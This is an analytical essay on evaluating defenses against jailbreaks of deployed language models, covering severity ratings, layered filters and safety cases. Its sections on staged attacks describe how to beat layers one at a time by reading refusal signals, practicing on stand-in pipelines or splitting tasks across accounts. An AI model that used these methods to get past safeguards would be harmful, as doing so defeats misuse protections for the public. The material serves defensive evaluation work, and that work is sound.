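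If the attacker gains no ability, the rating is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which raters can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, when a fix will take a long time or when the jailbreak is more dangerous combined with others that are still open. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also opened a reporting program for outside researchers and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

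Counting retries as an obstacle makes sense only when a person has to make them, because a script can retry with almost no effort. The third question is about human effort, so a rater should check whether the attacker can automate the retries before giving a low score.

Scores for secrecy can also go out of date quickly. UK AISI's automated attack took months to develop, so the jailbreaks it produced would score low on the fourth question. If someone leaked one, that score would jump, even though the model hadn't changed. When Anthropic scores ability, it recognizes that ratings depend on timing. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that helped find Log4Shell before then would have rated as severe, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

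Rating a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond other available tools is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but a competitor's poorly protected model can then lower the severity ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks. Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon bypass would probably rate CJS-0 for this reason. Anthropic therefore has an interest in how the scale treats such cases, so outside raters would make the scores more credible.

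### Pausing new releases

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with development. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism of the company from people in AI safety.

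A pause keeps exposure from rising, because a more capable model makes each day that a breach stays open more harmful and may bring new breaches. It does not close breaches in the models customers already use, so its benefit there depends on whether the company uses the time to repair its filters. Anthropic separately delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

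### Renewing defenses on a schedule

All of these repairs start after someone notices a problem, but cryptographers also have a way to limit damage that nobody has noticed. In 1991, Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung described a "mobile adversary", an attacker who can control only a few machines at a time but moves from one to another and could eventually reach them all. The defense is to restore the machines regularly and replace their secrets, so that what the attacker stole in one period is useless in the next.

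Later systems use this idea to protect a secret key. Suppose five machines each hold one share of the key, and any three shares reveal it while two reveal nothing. Machine i holds the value f(i), where f is a random quadratic curve and f(0) is the key. An attacker who steals one share a month has the key by the third month. To prevent this, the machines jointly choose a new random quadratic curve g each month, with g(0) = 0, and update their shares:

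new share of machine i = f(i) + g(i)

The key stays the same, because f(0) + g(0) = f(0), but last month's shares can't be combined with this month's, so the attacker would have to steal three shares within one month to recover the key. The guarantee also requires each machine to erase its old share and remove the intruder.

An AI service can renew some things in the same way, but an attacker keeps much of what they gain.

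| What the attacker has gained | What renewal can do |
|---|---|
| A stolen password or access token | Make it useless |
| A false memory or altered file in an agent's workspace | Remove it by restoring a clean copy |
| A shifted baseline in an anomaly detector | Undo the shift by returning to checked data |
| Knowledge of what gets past a filter | Make some of it out of date |
| Poisoned examples in the training data | Nothing, if the company retrains on the same data |
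| Answers the model has already given | Nothing |

Sangfor trains each new version of its filter from the original base model, so it can discard a bad update completely. But each version also learns from all the examples kept from earlier rounds, so a poisoned example would affect every later version. Ming and colleagues keep a person in charge of confirming threats partly to make the process harder to poison.

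How much it helps to replace a jailbreak filter depends on how much of the attacker's progress carries over to the new one. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days of learning to break a filter, and the company replaces the filter every 14 days. If half of the attacker's progress carries over each time, the attacker has 14 days' worth by the first replacement, 21 by the second and 24.5 by the third, and never exceeds 28. If 60% carries over, the attacker breaks through on about day 56. Nobody has measured how much carries over for commercial filters, but a company can get a rough idea by checking how many old jailbreaks still work on a newly trained version that wasn't trained on them.

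Renewal can also help the attacker if it erases what the company has learned. Clearing a monitor's history every night removes evidence of a slow attack, and letting flags on an account expire gives its owner more attempts. A company should renew passwords, workspaces and filters but keep its records of suspicious accounts and past attacks, as far as customers' privacy allows.

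## Writing the threat model and the safety claim for a deployed model

A company that says its filters "block 99% of attacks" tells its customers very little unless it also says who the attackers were and how it counted attacks. The attackers in its tests may have been experts who spent weeks on the filters, or a script that replayed old jailbreaks from the web. If the company counts each request as an attack, an attacker who fails 99 times and then succeeds still produces a 99% block rate.

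Suppose the company runs a coding assistant and wants to prevent it from helping people write malware. After more careful tests, it could write this instead:

> In October, we paid 40 people with jailbreaking experience to attack version 3.2 of the assistant. Each had up to 100 hours, ten accounts and 1,000 attempts, saw only a standard refusal, and faced the same bans as our customers. We counted a person as successful if one method produced working code for at least six of eight malware tasks. Six people succeeded. We estimate that a similar person has about a 15% chance of success within these limits (95% interval: 6% to 30%). We make no claim about people with more time or accounts, automated searches, or tasks split into harmless-looking pieces.

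This claim is less impressive than "99%", but a reader can tell who the attackers were, how many attempts and identities they had, what feedback they got, how long they spent and what counted as success. The exclusions in the last sentence are as useful as the 15%, because they show which attackers the company has no evidence about.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar order of work. Developers first state what their safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions. They then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests and decide whether all of this is enough. The safeguards fall into three groups: those that stop a user from getting harmful help, those that keep attackers off the service, and those that keep the others effective over time. A claim about persistent attackers usually needs all three, since a good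 filter is of limited use if attackers can keep returning or nobody updates it.

### Defining success

In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected the model's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfectly robust. This claim specifies the attackers' skill and time, but not how many accounts they have or what feedback they get.

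The same card includes interim results from UK AISI. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days of work, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not yet make it complete long tasks reliably.

Whether the classifiers met Anthropic's expectation depends on what counts as a breach. They failed within hours if a breach means one harmful answer, but held for the length of the test if it means getting a long task done reliably. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that work on one task from universal ones, but doesn't specify which kind the "several days" refers to. UK AISI also cautioned that its testers were adapting their methods to a new setting, so the hours they needed don't measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others.

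A claim therefore needs to list the kinds of help it covers. Anthropic later published such a list for Fable 5. The classifiers are meant to block all requests for things like ransomware. They are also meant to block work such as exploit development, even though security professionals do it legitimately. They are meant to allow much of the lower-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, though they block a good deal of it as a safety margin. Under this list, getting Fable to find an easy vulnerability does not count as a break.

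The threshold matters too. *AI Security Leaderboard* calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. A jailbreak that works on 60% would miss that threshold but meet one that requires only a majority.

Some defenses refer doubtful cases to a person, and the safety claim should state how referrals are counted. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that approve or block an agent's proposed actions. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as stopping the action. The right way to count referrals depends on whether anyone reviews them, and how well.

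### What each defense can support

For each defense, the table shows what it limits on a single attempt, how that limit changes as the attacker persists, and which measurement a reader should ask for.

| Defense | One attempt | Repetition | Learning | Accumulation | Fresh identities | Measurement to demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters that judge each request alone | Chance that one input gets through | Chance of a breach rises | Chance can jump once the attacker finds a universal jailbreak | Little protection if every piece looks harmless | Filter works as before, but the attacker gets more attempts | Success at N attempts per target; share of skilled testers who succeed by each hour |
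| Rate limits and bans | No limit on whether an attempt works | Cap on attempts per account | Attacker draws fewer flags, so accounts last longer | Pieces that draw no flags don't count toward a ban | Cap grows with the number of accounts | Attempts before closure; full price of a new account |
| Monitoring across accounts | Chance of catching a group of linked requests | More requests give more evidence | Attacker disguises the links | Works only if the monitor links the pieces | Unlinked accounts look like new customers | Share of whole campaigns stopped, with retries, at a stated rate of false blocks |
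| Poisoning certificate | Number of changed examples that cannot alter a prediction | Each new example uses up some of the limit | No effect, since the proof covers every choice of examples | Lapses when the total passes the limit | Defeats caps on each contributor | Limit for the whole dataset, compared with what one attacker could have added so far |
| Anomaly detector that retrains | Size of one departure from normal | Small departures add up | Attacker stays just below the alarm | Baseline shifts toward the attack | Attacker supplies more of the traffic | Largest total shift from a frozen reference; share of alarms that are correct |
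| Permission limits enforced by code | Forbidden action cannot happen | No change | No change unless the attacker finds a bug or a gap in the rules | Permitted actions may combine into harm | No change if the rules cover every account | Result when the attacker controls the model's output; legitimate tasks lost |
| Differential privacy | Privacy loss from one answer | Losses add up to a known limit | Limit already allows for it | Limit already allows for it | No change if all accounts share one budget | Total privacy loss over the life of the data |
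| Repair | No limit on the first breach | Shortens the time a breach works | Attacker may find a variant | Cannot take back answers already given | Fix applies to new accounts too | Days from first use to repair; time to find the next variant |

For filters, the cost per successful attack can be more informative than the success rate. *TRACE* divides the cost of a success against the defended model by the cost against the same model without the defense. If a success costs 50 cents without a filter and $50 with it, the ratio is 100. That is a large improvement, but $50 won't stop many people, so a company should publish the dollar figures as well as the ratio.

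### How layers combine

Most services use several defenses, and companies often assume that an attacker has to beat all of them in the same attempt by chance. Suppose a request must get past three defenses and each lets through 1 attempt in 100. If the defenses fail independently, 1 attempt in a million gets past all three, so the attacker needs a million attempts on average.

Now suppose the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep the part of the prompt that beat the earlier layers. Beating each layer takes 100 attempts on average, so the whole search takes about 300:

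beaten together: 1/(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) = 1,000,000 attempts

beaten one at a time: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ = 300 attempts

About 95% of such attackers would finish within 630 attempts. A fourth layer of the same quality would raise the million attempts to 100 million, but the 300 only to 400.

Even an attacker who can't separate the layers may need far fewer than a million attempts, because layers often fail on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that see the same input:

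P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. If each layer lets through 1 attempt in 100 and ρ is zero, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If ρ is 0.3, about 1 in 330 does.

Yang measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both. If the judges' errors were independent, only about 1.1% would have. Pairing one judge with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and the judge, almost exactly what we would expect if their errors were independent.

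Combining different kinds of defense therefore seems better than adding a second judge, but the evidence doesn't establish a worst case because no attacker adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas they weren't written for.

Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth, but caught no more of the harmful actions that a group of three judges had let through. A company choosing a new filter should test it on attacks that get past its existing ones.

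An attacker can also search for inputs that defeat every layer at once, so the assembled stack needs its own test. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Their estimates from tests of the stack's parts understated how many attacks got through the whole stack in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. They also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

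The results depended heavily on the attacker. One guard model cut the success rate of an automated search from 74% to 3%. A different attacker, which used a language model to rewrite its own prompts, got past the same guard in 19% of attacks with only a thirtieth of the search budget.

### The staged attack and what refusals reveal

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) showed in *STACK* that attacking layers one at a time works on language models. They built a pipeline from open models, with one filter on the request and another on the answer, and set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is stricter than most businesses could tolerate. They tested their best pipeline on a set of extremely harmful requests. An earlier attack that rephrases requests persuasively never succeeded, even with 40 tries at each request. The staged attack, which found a way past each component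 separately and then combined them, succeeded on 71% of the requests.

This attack took about 500 hours on a data-center chip, and the attacker could see which component had blocked each attempt. In a second attack, the attacker couldn't see this and practiced on a stand-in pipeline instead. That attack succeeded on 33% of requests and took only 15 chip-hours. It would be harder to catch through account monitoring, because the practice happens elsewhere and the real service receives only the final 40 tries per request.

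The 33% may somewhat overstate what the attacker can do. To save time, the researchers picked the most promising candidates by testing them on the target's individual components, though they say testing on the whole pipeline would also work. The practiced attack would also have failed against a filter that checks the answer while the model is writing it, as some commercial filters do.

A refusal shouldn't reveal which layer produced it. When McKenzie and colleagues did their work, Claude Opus 4's API disclosed the layer directly, and they could infer it for GPT-5 from indirect signs. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running each request through every layer, even after one has flagged it, so that response time doesn't reveal which layer flagged it.

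With uniform refusals, the company pays to process requests that it will refuse anyway, and an honest customer can't tell whether to reword a question or report a mistake. An appeals process could give customers the reason for a refusal later, when it is less useful to an attacker running a rapid search.

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does on most of its interfaces, serves honest customers better than refusing. But a customer who can tell which model answered also knows that a classifier flagged the request.

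Hiding which layer blocked a request still lets the attacker see whether it was blocked or allowed, which was enough for UK AISI's automated attack. The attacker can also still practice on a stand-in system. To make that less effective, McKenzie and colleagues suggest that companies avoid releasing their filters or closely related ones, and train the filters on private data so that attacks developed on public models are less likely to transfer.

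### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

A company can't tell whether a model is safe to release from a claim such as "15% within 100 hours" alone, even if the claim is well tested. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the missing step as setting thresholds that link measured results to decisions. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a particular setting.

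*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. It covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its calculation has four steps.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that someone pursuing a particular kind of large-scale harm would need to make.
2. Paid testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each tester completes over time.
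3. The developer uses these records to estimate how much time the safeguards add to a real attempt.
4. A model of attackers' behavior converts the added time into expected harm per year.

In the last step:

expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The average is over how long different people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards delay an attacker without changing what the attacker could achieve with the answers. If an attacker needs 30 days with an unguarded model to reach a given chance of success, and the safeguards add 60 days, the attacker reaches that chance on day 90. The developer then subtracts the harm it would expect if nobody had released the model.

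For example, suppose ten people a year attempt the harm, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. If half of them would persist for 30 days, an unguarded model leads to 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 successes a year. If only 1 in 20 would persist for 90 days, the safeguards cut that to 0.05. (For simplicity, this ignores what the attackers could do without the model.)

During the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to replace the account to their record. Actually banning them would interrupt their search and make the results erratic. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester draws 100 flags before a breach, and the service closes accounts at the fifth flag, the breach would have used up 20 accounts. At three hours per account, the developer adds 60 hours. Experts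 have to adjust this estimate for methods that the testers can't legally try, such as using stolen documents.

The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. During the test, it also updates them after every three completed requests. Otherwise, testers who find a jailbreak could use it on every request until the next daily update, while a real novice might benefit from only a few answers a day.

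The developer also keeps testing after release and promises that if the estimated risk is heading above its threshold, it will act within a month, restricting access if necessary. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. But the simulation used example figures and assumed that the jailbreak wouldn't change how many people made attempts. This assumption seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could easily attract more people. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if someone could cause the harm within days.

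The tests can measure how long people like the testers take to get past the safeguards. Experts have to guess the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers will persist and how likely they are to succeed without AI. Those guesses can matter more than the measurements. In the example above, if 1 in 5 people would persist for 90 days instead of 1 in 20, the expected number of successes quadruples, although the safeguards and test results are the same. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model. I agree, if the developer publishes the guesses and shows how the answer changes with them.

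The argument also depends on the claim that the model can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices. The tests of the safeguards don't address this claim, and it would be hard to defend for some current models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that without safeguards, their underlying model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. A safety case for such a model would have to cover those attackers too.

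### One service and three attackers

The same defenses can support different claims, depending on the attacker. Suppose the coding assistant's filter passes 1 in 10,000 ordinary attempts and flags half of them, and the company closes an account at its fifth flag. About once a month, someone publishes a jailbreak that works for two days before the company fixes it. Access rules enforced by code also keep the assistant from opening other customers' files.

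| Attacker | Resources | Most likely way in | What the company can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | One account, one evening | A published jailbreak | On a typical day, about a 93% chance that no published jailbreak works |
| Skilled individual | Ten accounts, 100 hours | A new jailbreak | About a 15% chance of success within these limits |
| Well-funded group | 5,000 accounts, ten full-time staff, one year | Several new jailbreaks, or a task split between accounts | No useful limit on malware help, but no access to other customers' files if the rules and code are correct |

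A casual user who invents their own prompts has about a 0.1% chance of success before the ban, by the earlier ban formula. Copying a published jailbreak is much more likely to succeed, because at least one works on about 2 days in 30. The true risk is probably higher, since people tend to try a jailbreak when they first hear about it. Faster repair would therefore help far more against casual users than a better filter. The claim "a casual user is very unlikely to succeed" also doesn't mean that none will, since if 10,000 casual users try their own prompts, about ten will succeed.

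For the skilled individual, the ban formula gives only a 1% chance of success with ten accounts, but it assumes the attacker doesn't learn. The test with 40 people is better evidence, and it gives 15% per person. If 20 such people try independently in a year, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds, and if that person publishes the method, casual users can copy it.

The well-funded group could spend about 15,000 hours on the search. At the testers' rate, it would expect to find about 24 breaches. Even at a tenth of that rate, it would have a 91% chance of finding at least one. It could also split its tasks between accounts and never need a jailbreak. The company can promise to repair breaches quickly, but a group that uses one sparingly may go unnoticed for months. However, the group's money and patience don't weaken the rule about other customers' files, although they do give the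 group more time to look for a bug.

These claims may be acceptable for ordinary malware, which a well-funded group could probably write anyway. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the company would need to remove the capability or restrict who can use it.

### Common errors

Several mistakes can make a claim look stronger than its evidence, or hard to interpret at all.

- Testing on exempt accounts without saying so. UK AISI did disclose this about its automated attack. Without that note, readers might assume that the attack had overcome bans too. A company that makes such exemptions has to test its bans separately before taking credit for them.
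- Treating accounts as people. If one attacker opens 1,000 accounts and succeeds with one, the success rate is 0.1% per account and 100% per attacker.
- Assuming that layers are independent. A reader should ask for a test of the assembled stack by someone who knows how it works.
- Reporting only first-attempt success. If an attacker made ten tries at each request without learning anything, the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reports for Astra would be consistent with success on anywhere from 8.5% to 59% of requests.
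- Comparing results from unequal budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many evaluations still do this, because they run each attack with its original search settings.
- Trusting a zero from an imperfect judge. The automated judges behind *AI Security Leaderboard* missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample. A test that records no successes may therefore have had one or two.
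- Leaving out the version. Yang requested one version of a model as a judge and got a different one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field recording which model had answered each call. A company that doesn't check that field could publish a claim about a model it never tested.
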